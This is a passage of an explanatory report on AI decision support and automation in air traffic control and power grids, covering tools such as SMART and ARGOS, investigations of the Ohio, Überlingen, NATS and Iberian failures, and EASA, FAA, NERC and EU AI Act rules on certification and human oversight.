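By 10 November, according to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That comes to

180 / 50 = 3.6 flights a day,

and a total of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) points out that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. Nor did it say how often local facilities accepted the recommendations.

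The savings are hard to interpret without a comparison. Airlines and traffic managers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART, so some of the 180 might have taken a better route anyway. The average also leaves out the effect on other flights. If a reroute saves one aircraft 10 minutes but adds 4 minutes each to three others on a newly crowded route, the total delay rises by 2 minutes.

The FAA could test this without taking any new risk. SMART would produce recommendations every day, but the command centre would forward them only on randomly chosen days. On other days, traffic managers would work as before. Comparing delay and fuel use for all flights, not only those rerouted, would show whether the tool helped overall. Recording which recommendations were rejected and why would also help the FAA find where the software goes wrong.

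### A sector planner that supervisors can steer

Decisions about sectors are even further removed from the instruction to the pilot, because they determine which controller will give it. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has developed an assistant to help with these decisions. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the project, describes the assistant as an interactive version of CMA-ES, the search method that Falcon uses.

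In an interactive search, a person's judgement can replace or adjust the scores that the program uses to pick the layouts on which it bases the next batch. Suppose a supervisor has to place one boundary between two sectors, and the program proposes lines 10, 20, 30 and 40 miles from the western edge. The line at 30 miles divides the traffic most evenly, but the supervisor prefers the one at 10 and then the one at 20, because fewer aircraft would cross the boundary and need a handover. If the program gives the first choice twice the weight of the second, it centres its next batch at

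(2 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 3 ≈ 13 miles.

After a few rounds, the proposals should reflect a preference that nobody wrote into the program. The figures are invented, and real layouts involve many boundaries and heights at once. The supervisor also keeps practising part of the job, because judging the layouts requires thinking about the traffic. But a supervisor who always favours familiar layouts will steer the search back to them and may never see a better one.

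The assistant is still a research tool. In his presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, says that AI4REALNET runs until March 2027 and that humans remain accountable for the decisions. The software package he describes is built around a power grid simulator. Its listed community includes the grid companies RTE and TenneT but no air traffic organisation, so the sector planner may be further from operational use than the grid tools.

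### Why planners get advice first

The table compares the tools by how far they look ahead and who makes the decision.

| Tool | What it proposes | Who decides | How far ahead | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFACTS and the US conflict probe | Nothing; they predict conflicts and test ideas | Controller | About 20 minutes | In daily use |
| Speed requests for arrivals | A change of speed | Controller | Before the aircraft nears its destination | In daily use |
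| ARGOS | Instructions to aircraft | Software for simple flights, controller for complex ones | Minutes | Prototype |
| SMART | Routes and departure times | Managers at local facilities | Hours to weeks | In use, validation continuing |
| AI4REALNET sector planner | Sector layouts | Supervisor | Typically one to two hours | Research |

The time available to review advice explains only part of this pattern. A traffic manager with three hours can check a reroute against another forecast or telephone an airline, while a controller with two minutes can do little more than look for an obvious fault. But sector supervisors also have an hour or more, and they still have no comparable tool in service.

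The consequences of a mistake probably matter at least as much. A bad reroute wastes fuel or causes a delay, and controllers can still separate any aircraft it brings too close together. A wrong tactical instruction has far fewer safeguards. Planning tools also had an existing market. Air Space Intelligence had sold similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers, whose dispatchers face many of the same questions about weather and routes. Existing planning methods also left much room for improvement. In Grist's *The surprising climate benefits of modernizing air traffic control*, the aerospace engineer Max Li says American controllers still use a rudimentary procedure to estimate how many aircraft an airport can take.

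People with more time to check a recommendation can still miss a bad one. SMART's recommendations pass through three groups of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each group catches half of the bad ones. One in eight would get through if the groups checked independently, but nearly half might if all three relied on the same faulty forecast or each assumed that another had checked it. Like controllers, traffic managers can also lose skill and rely too much on software. They have time to work out some plans themselves before looking at the recommendation, which would keep them in practice for a day when SMART is unavailable.

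### What reaches the sector

Planning tools leave controllers all of their practice in solving conflicts, which ARGOS would not do for simple flights. They do change which conflicts arise. The number of pairs of aircraft in a sector, a rough guide to how many conflicts are possible, is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* aircraft. Suppose one sector has 15 aircraft and its neighbour 9. Together they have

105 + 36 = 141 pairs.

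If a planner moves three flights so that each sector has 12, the total number of pairs falls to 132, and the busier controller's share falls from 105 to 66. This benefit lasts as long as traffic stays at that level. But the FAA also wants SMART to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft. If planners respond to the better balance by letting both sectors fill up to 15, there will be 210 pairs, 59% more than after the move, with 25% more aircraft.

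Both controllers would then be as busy as the busier one was before, and neither could easily take extra flights. If the storm turned towards the new route, the planners would have fewer places to send the traffic, and the controllers would have to improvise with full sectors. The controllers might also have had less recent practice with disorderly traffic, because the planning had worked well on most other days.

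Rerouted flights can also be unfamiliar to controllers, who know where aircraft in their sector usually climb, turn and meet. An efficient new route may create a crossing they have rarely seen. At fewer than four reroutes a day, SMART is unlikely to have had much effect of this kind by November, but the effect could become noticeable if the tool shapes a large share of the schedule.

A planner could reduce the problem by telling the sector team in advance which flights will arrive on unusual routes, why, and what will happen to them if the weather forecast is wrong. The FAA could also compare sectors that receive many rerouted flights with similar ones that receive few. It could record late conflict alerts, requests to reduce traffic and controllers' ratings of their workload, because savings in time and fuel would not show whether controllers were finding the traffic harder to understand.

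## What accident and outage investigations show

Researchers have rarely tested what happens in a control room when a tool that everyone depends on suddenly stops, but accident investigators have studied real cases. Official reports on two grid failures and two air traffic failures help show whether automation was missing, had broken down, or had left people unaware of what was happening. Most of the events involved more than one of these problems.

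### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped without notice

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its final report (2004), the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a grid company in northern Ohio.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever equipment failed or went outside its limits. At about 14:14 the alarm software stalled, but the operators' screens didn't show that it had. The computer running it failed at 14:41. A backup computer took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the machines and believed they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

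Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although each was carrying less than its rated limit. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms and did not recognise that the alarm system had failed until about 15:42. Other companies telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators' own system seemed to show normal conditions. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not correct them because its state estimation had given no usable results for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

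At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes. Protection relays contributed by disconnecting lines that were overloaded but had no fault. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 would have prevented the wider blackout.

The operators had an hour between the loss of FirstEnergy's first major line and the moment the failure became uncontrollable, and for 37 minutes of that hour they did not know their alarms were not working. The task force recommended better real-time tools and emergency training, and wider use of automatic load shedding, which disconnects consumers when voltage falls too low. It also criticised FirstEnergy for having no procedure to tell operators whether their monitoring tools were working.

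### Überlingen, 2002: one controller and reduced equipment

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2004) reported that much of the control room's usual support was missing.

One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Engineers were working on the radar system, which was running in a reduced mode in which the short-term conflict alert gave no visual warning. The audible warning still worked, but nobody in the room reported hearing it. Engineers had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup line had a fault, so the controller lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen airport about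 a late arrival. About two minutes before the collision, equipment in Karlsruhe, Germany, showed the conflict to a controller there, who tried repeatedly to phone Zurich but could not get through.

At 23:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Russian crew of the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers, instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller repeated the instruction without knowing about the TCAS advice, which the aircraft did not transmit to the ground. The aircraft collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, at 23:35:32.

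The conflict was simple, and a controller with a working warning and a colleague at the second workstation would probably have solved it minutes earlier. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had told staff about the maintenance without explaining which functions they would lose. The BFU recommended proper staffing at night, better planning of maintenance and telephones that redirect calls when the main system is off. It also wanted pilots everywhere to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, which gives an automatic system priority over the controller in the last seconds before a collision.

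### The United Kingdom, 2023: from 800 flight plans an hour to 60

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the program at Swanwick that prepares flight data for controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program had to find the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, and it selected the code DVL. That code stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and in the airline's original plan it referred to Devil's Lake. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered.

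The designers had built the program to shut down rather than pass on data that might be corrupt. The backup then took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and shut down too. The whole failure took about 20 seconds. Staff learned at once from an alarm that automatic processing had stopped, but they did not know why.

The program normally handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at peaks. Staff typing in plans by hand could manage about 60, or 7.5% of a busy rate of 800. Swanwick had seven terminals for this work, enough to correct the few plans that the software rejected on an ordinary day. At 800 new plans an hour, a team that can process 60 falls behind by

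800 − 60 = 740 plans an hour.

Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours of traffic, but it became less accurate as flights changed. Staff therefore concentrated on updating data for aircraft already in the air, and NATS asked for limits on departures. The limit for all British airspace was 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. NATS began to ease the restrictions at 15:24 and lifted the last at 18:03. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

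Much of the delay came from finding the right expert. The engineer on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site after failing to solve the problem remotely. Staff called in a design expert only after more than three hours, and the manufacturer after more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Until then, every time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same flight plan and shut down again.

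NATS calculated that a manual fallback with 80% of the program's capacity would need about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. Even if it prevented the entire loss, it would pay for itself only if such failures happened at least once every

75 / 10.75 ≈ 7 to 100 / 10.75 ≈ 9 years.

NATS had specified that the flight-plan program must cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the necessary logic and testing missed the omission. The program had processed more than 15 million plans without this fault occurring, so nobody has a good estimate of how often something similar will happen. NATS opposed a large manual fallback, arguing in part that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The review panel accepted that a fallback on this scale was not justified, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements that would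 keep more flights moving. It also recommended matching engineering cover to traffic and reviewing how NATS checks software.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a voltage rise too fast for manual switching

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. It was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, led by two people from companies unaffected by the blackout.

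*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why voltage tends to rise when power lines carry less current. Lines both produce and absorb reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. The amount a line absorbs rises with the square of its current, so if the current falls by a fifth, absorption falls by 36% (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>). Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Many conventional power plants adjust their absorption automatically when the voltage changes. Spanish wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.

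Two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid, began at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators responded with measures agreed in advance with France, including reconnecting lines and cutting exports. These worked but left less current on each line, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors because the oscillations had lowered voltages, and at 12:22 they began reconnecting them by hand. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid company's own account, operators also asked a gas plant in the south to start, but it needed an hour and a half.

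Manual switching helped keep the voltage steady until 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's final report and gives the rest of the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
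| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

In the first minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. If they had been absorbing 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output (an illustrative ratio), the grid would have lost

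500 × 0.2 = 100 megavars

of absorption just when it needed more. Each plant that disconnected took away further absorption, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Some had protection set to act at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had meant it for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting consumers can make excessive voltage worse.

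According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation, operators had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected at 12:32, and manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and wanted more generators, including renewable plants, to respond directly to voltage.

Operators had little time to respond before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that in one ten-minute period that day, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings. These 24 actions averaged one every 25 seconds. At that rate, operators could have completed two more in the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. The next large loss came 19 seconds later. A blog post that reprints part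 of the panel's report, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), adds that Spanish voltages were more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. The official system for classifying incidents counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

Automatic switching is already common elsewhere. It controls about half of this kind of equipment in France, according to EPRI, an American research institute. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

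### What Spanish operators could see earlier

Operators might still have prevented the blackout with earlier decisions. The night before, one of the two power plants scheduled to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. Red Eléctrica had hours to decide whether to schedule a replacement, and it did not schedule one. Bialek (2026) says in a separate presentation that the rise in voltage was not unexpected.

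Red Eléctrica maintains that the grid was in a normal state at noon, with no sign of what would follow. EPRI disagrees, citing large voltage swings from 10:30 and recorded telephone calls in which operators discussed the shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. Both accounts come from interested parties. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's work. The panel's findings do not fully support either side. It found weaknesses in the grid's voltage control, but also found that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

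According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power supplied by generators fell short of what the grid required. Operators took more than 100 manual actions affecting voltage that morning, and such frequent switching may have made it harder to keep track of the grid's condition. At the fastest pace EPRI describes, they would have taken 12 actions between one contingency analysis result and the next, even if the analysis ran every five minutes.

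EPRI's review drew on the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one, and found no account of which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Better decision support might have warned operators that reducing the oscillations would raise the voltage too far, but the evidence EPRI examined doesn't show whether such a tool was missing, wrong or ignored.

### More automation or a better fallback

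The comparison shows why these events have supported opposite arguments about automation.

| Event | Missing or stopped | What staff did not know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Alarms and the coordinator's state estimation | That the alarms had stopped | About an hour from the first major line loss |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Visual conflict warning, main telephones, second controller | That TCAS had told the passenger jet to climb | 43 seconds from the first instruction to descend |
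| United Kingdom, 2023 | Flight plan processing, including the backup | Why processing had stopped | Hours, because of stored data and flight limits |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Automatic reactor switching; voltage response from most renewables | The shortfall in reactive power | 57 seconds from the start of the fast rise to the first large loss |

The Iberian blackout is the best argument for more automation, because a person cannot respond reliably when voltage gets out of control within a minute. The BFU's advice to follow TCAS rests on the same reasoning. But both cases concern narrow, urgent tasks with a measurable goal, like those of protection relays. They do not support giving an operator a list of proposed actions at 12:32, when nobody would have had time to compare them. To be useful, decision support would have had to come earlier, when the company was choosing which plants to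 run or how to calm the oscillations.

The Ohio case supports a different remedy, which is to monitor the alarm system itself. The operators had enough time to act, but they assumed that no alarms meant no problems. If the alarm program had sent a test message every minute, and a separate device had sounded a warning when two in a row failed to arrive, the operators would have known about the failure by around 14:16, almost 50 minutes before FirstEnergy's first major line disconnected. Automatic reactor switching needs the same protection, because on a calm day operators can't tell a switch that has stopped working from one that has had no reason to act.

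Backups also need to differ from the systems they replace. In Ohio the second computer took over the stalled program, and at Swanwick the second copy of the software made the same error as the first. Both backups protected against broken hardware but not faulty software. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers this expensive. The review recommended that NATS explain which systems have this protection.

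A manual fallback doesn't have to match the automatic system's capacity if the organisation can reduce demand quickly. NATS kept flying safe by cutting traffic to what its staff could handle, though this severely disrupted passengers' travel. This works only with some warning, since aircraft already on their way still need a controller. Grid operators can reduce demand in an emergency only by disconnecting consumers, and in Spain even that was the wrong response. A grid company therefore has to keep spare voltage control running before trouble starts, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

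### What the reports cannot show

Investigators study events that went badly, so their reports contain little evidence of how often people or automation prevented an accident. Suppose software makes 20 dangerous errors in a year and operators catch 18 of them (invented figures). The two accidents each lead to a report on failed automation, but the 18 rescues may leave no public record. Anyone who had read only those reports would see a change that prevented the two accidents as an improvement, even if it made operators miss five of the other errors. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the engineer Keith Bell's view that grid operators mostly succeed in keeping their systems secure. That is very likely true, but four investigations of failures cannot confirm it or show how much of the success is due to software.

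Claims about what would have happened under another design also vary in strength. Power Magazine reports simulations by the expert panel in which larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the Iberian cascade, while UKERC quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the region synchronized with the European grid. A good model can address these questions because they concern physics. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the collapse on a standard test grid, which lets researchers try other forms of control, though that grid differs from Spain's. Simulations of this kind cannot show whether the Zurich controller would have looked at the right screen if the visual warning had been working.

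Such claims can also serve the interests of the people who make them. Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes a study, done for an association of Spanish electricity companies, that blames Red Eléctrica. EPRI warns that hindsight can make a sequence of events seem predictable when it was not. A proposed remedy may cause new failures. Automatic reactors would probably have reacted faster at 12:32, but poorly designed ones might have switched on and off repeatedly during the earlier oscillations.

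Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence. On the evening of 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, voltages in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed the 435-kilovolt limit, but the grid did not collapse. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on that evening. Comparing it with 28 April might show whether operators, automatic controls or luck prevented a blackout on 22 April.

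## Licensing, certification and legal responsibility

The law requires licensed controllers, certified grid operators and, in Europe, a safety argument for every change to an air traffic system. But none of these rules requires a person to come up with each instruction or switching action, and some let a machine's decision override a person's, so the law alone does not explain why people still make these decisions.

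### Who answers for keeping aircraft apart

International rules make the controller responsible for separating aircraft under air traffic control, while the captain keeps final authority over the aircraft. Airlines, airports, air forces and technical staff influence how traffic flows, but Mussi and colleagues write that one person, either a supervisor or a tactical controller, typically makes the final decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that people, from strategic planners to controllers, bear ultimate responsibility for safety.

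The rules already relieve controllers of some responsibility when one automatic system takes over. When a pilot reports following an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path. The controller also stops being responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre, until the crew is back on its clearance or has accepted a new one. This works because TCAS has a narrow task and the pilot's report marks the handover. There is no such clear boundary when software proposes a climb six minutes ahead, because the controller could have refused the climb or changed it later.

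### Licences and changes to the system

UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the requirements for training controllers, and the regulator's document CAP 794 sorts these requirements by type of control. According to Carvell and colleagues, NATS tests 39 of the resulting objectives in practical exercises. It tests others, such as aviation law and knowledge of air traffic systems, in written and oral exams, which Hawk and Falcon did not take.

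An air traffic controller's licence requires a medical certificate and proof of language ability, which only a person can have. After college, trainees qualify for particular sectors by working real traffic under supervision. To stay qualified, they must work a minimum number of hours and pass regular competence checks. These rules give some protection against loss of skill, but an hour counts whether the controller spent it solving conflicts or watching software solve them. If software took over the simple flights, controllers could meet the requirement with much less practice than they get today.

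A control centre therefore needs licensed people at its workstations, however they arrive at their instructions. A controller who reads out a program's proposal is still using the licence.

Approving new equipment is a bigger obstacle. European rules treat a control centre's people, procedures and equipment as one "functional system", according to slides from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025). A tool that proposes headings changes the controller's job as well as the software, so the centre has to show that the whole system will be safe. It sets out what will change, what could go wrong, the evidence that the risks are acceptable, and how it will check this in service. It then notifies the authority, which decides whether to review the change. If it does, the centre must wait for approval.

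Some equipment also needs a separate certificate or declaration. EASA admits in the same slides that the scope of this requirement needs clarifying and that its link to the functional system is "not obvious".

If the safety argument for a conflict-solving tool relies on controllers catching its bad advice, the authority can reasonably ask how often they will. In the earlier invented example, controllers had to catch 80% of the software's errors just to do as well as they did without it, and no experiment has measured what share they catch with a realistic tool. A control centre that lacks the evidence to justify automated decisions might wrongly conclude that the law forbids them.

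### EASA's classes of AI

EASA sorts AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The classes in this table come from EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding early guidance for companies, and from EASA (2026), a paper for a meeting of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. The examples are not EASA's.

| Class | Division of work | Possible example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
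| 0 | Software gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded traffic data |
| 1A | Software adds to what a person can perceive or analyse | Predicting climb rates for a conflict display |
| 1B | Software helps a person choose; the person decides and acts | Suggesting three safe headings |
| 2A, 2B | Software may choose and act, but a person oversees everything and can override it | Solving simple conflicts unless the controller stops it |
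| 3A | Software has full authority; a person monitors from a distance as a safeguard | Running night traffic and alerting a controller to problems |
| 3B | Software decides and acts without a person | Running a sector with nobody on duty |

In Level 2A the software helps with the person's task, while in Level 2B the person and software work together more closely, toward a shared goal, and adjust to each other.

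The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, software can choose an action and carry it out, but the person "consistently remains accountable for the operations". EASA justifies this by requiring that the person have full oversight and be able to override the software at any time. ARGOS, the Maastricht centre's prototype, would be hard to classify. Its developers describe controllers as "barely in the loop" for simple flights, which sounds more like Level 3A. If the centre called it Level 2 because a controller could in principle take over any flight, the controller would be accountable for aircraft that the design encouraged them not to monitor.

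EASA's rules for such systems are still in draft. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. For air traffic, an EASA planning document lists the regulations on controller licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment among those the agency expects to amend. EASA's account of its work in September 2026 mentions the first proposal but not the second.

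In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time. Comments closed on 12 August. Companies do not have to wait for the final rules, since EASA has already applied its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

Aviation software usually gains approval through a set of linked documents. Engineers write down what the system must do, break that into smaller requirements, and write and test code for each one. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, or any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

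Such a check should have caught the fault behind the British flight-plan failure of 2023. A reviewer tracing NATS's requirement on duplicate codes should have found nothing in the program that implemented it. The omission was missed, which shows that the check depends on people doing it thoroughly.

A reviewer can't trace a requirement such as "pass at least 5 miles from other aircraft" all the way through a neural network, because no group of the network's adjustable numbers corresponds to it. The network's behaviour comes from training examples, and EASA says requirements may not be able to describe that behaviour fully. Engineers can still trace the ordinary code around the network, including a separate check that rejects unsafe headings.

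EASA's alternative, "learning assurance", examines the data and the training process. Developers state the conditions in which the software is meant to work, show that the training data cover them, and test the software on cases it has not seen. A personal blog post summarising the June draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can no longer trace an output to a rule can still confirm that the case lay within the limits the developers tested.

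Testing alone would take an enormous number of cases. Suppose a centre wants 95% confidence that the software gets fewer than one conflict in 100,000 dangerously wrong. If it makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the centre needs

(1 − 0.00001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 300,000.

At 10 conflicts an hour (another invented figure), that would take 30,000 hours of live traffic, or almost three and a half years without a break. A simulator could run the tests much faster, but the reliability of its results would depend on how realistically it modelled traffic, weather and pilots. Retraining the network could also change its behaviour in cases it had already passed, so developers would have to repeat many of the tests.

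EASA therefore limits learned software to less critical functions for now. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, with 1 the most demanding. Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept software trained on labelled examples only at levels 3 and 4, and software that finds patterns in unlabelled data only at level 4. The paper also ruled out giving a component a less demanding level than it would otherwise need. According to mefby, the June draft would allow a level one step less demanding, within limits, for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This would help a tool that prevents many ordinary errors but makes a few of its own. The evidence would be hard to get, because developers would need a fair estimate of how many errors the tool prevents and how many it makes before it had been used much in service.

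These limits explain why control centres don't use neural networks to issue instructions, but not why they lack decision tools in general, because Hawk follows written rules and Carvell and colleagues describe ARGOS as built on rules of thumb too. EASA has noticed that its high standards push some companies back towards software based on explicit knowledge. Such software is easier to trace, but its rules can still be bad, as Hawk's exam results show.

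### The American approach

The FAA runs air traffic control in the United States and oversees its safety through a separate office, so approval for a new tool such as SMART comes from inside the agency. The audit that House Democrats requested would add an outside check. SMART does not raise the hardest legal question, because controllers remain responsible for separation.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA says it wants to work within existing safety requirements and introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. This distinction is useful for approval because a fixed program can be the same one that its developers tested. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since that can blur who is responsible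 for it. EASA describes in more detail how people and software might share authority, but its AI classes, like the FAA's roadmap, are not binding rules.

### What the law asks of grid operators

The 2003 blackout led Congress to make reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the US energy regulator approves them. One standard requires grid companies to staff their real-time positions with NERC-certified operators, who earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education.

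Other NERC standards give the control room its authority. The company responsible for a part of the grid must act to keep it reliable, or instruct others to act. Recipients must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would damage equipment. Companies must also give operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment, which is sensible given the Ohio alarm failure.

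The standards require a certified person in the room, but they allow some actions to be automatic. Protection relays disconnect lines on their own, and automatic schemes can shut down power plants or disconnect consumers after a particular failure. PJM's strategy chief rules out autonomous operation of the grid, but that is a company policy that goes further than the standards.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats the software as an aid to operators, who keep responsibility for decisions. The paper offers advice on applying existing standards and has no legal force. More detailed guidance may come from SAFERai.power, a project led by EPRI with NERC among its founding members. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the project will produce a free toolkit for judging whether an AI application is ready for use, including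 how it might fail and how much autonomy it should have. It could help a company decide what evidence to request from a supplier, but using it will be voluntary.

In the European Union, each grid company certifies its own operators, who may not work unsupervised in real-time operation without a certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the company can take practical experience into account when renewing it. The company could therefore require operators to solve some congestion cases by hand without a change in the law.

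### The EU AI Act and electricity supply

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the deadline for meeting these duties in critical infrastructure, among other uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, and that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish their work. Companies that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it.

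It is unclear whether the high-risk duties will cover a tool such as GridOptions, even though the power grid is critical infrastructure. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. But its introductory text describes systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property without being necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An AI alarm for overheating lines would fit that description well. A planning tool that finds cheaper ways to avoid congestion fits less well, although following a bad plan could damage equipment.

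The Act also applies only to AI systems, which must infer how to produce their outputs. European Commission guidelines exclude some established kinds of mathematical optimisation from that definition. GridOptions began without machine learning, so calling it AI doesn't settle whether the Act covers it. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Swissgrid's autopilot operates outside the EU, so the Act would apply to it only in special circumstances, such as when its output is used within the EU.

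The Act's oversight duty does not apply to everything that acts without a person. A protection relay with a fixed threshold can black out a town without human approval, but it falls outside the Act because it makes no inferences. A machine-learning program may fall inside the Act even if it only makes suggestions. This distinction makes some sense, because engineers can calculate in advance when the relay will act.

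Air traffic control is not on the Act's list of high-risk critical infrastructure. Instead, Article 108 changes EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. When an air traffic control centre has to comply therefore depends on when the EU adopts EASA's rules, not on the 2027 and 2028 deadlines.

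### Can a person with minutes to decide provide oversight?

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* interprets the words "where appropriate" elsewhere in the Act to mean that lawmakers did not intend to require every oversight feature in every system.

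Time affects these abilities very differently. Operators can learn a tool's limits in training, and they can reject a proposal in a second. Finding out whether the proposal is wrong takes much longer. Suppose software advises the operator with eight minutes to decide to split a substation. With 500 failures on the N-1 list (an invented number) and one second for each simulation, a full check of the new layout would take

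500 / 60 ≈ 8.3 minutes.

Parallel computers can finish sooner, but then the operator is relying on a second program, which may share the first one's errors.

Stopping the software is only useful if the person can manage what comes next. Swissgrid's operators could switch off the autopilot and let the secondary reserves cover the imbalance while they took over. A controller who stopped software in charge of 20 aircraft would have to start separating all of them at once. A stop button there would still satisfy the wording of the law, but using it would not make the situation safer.

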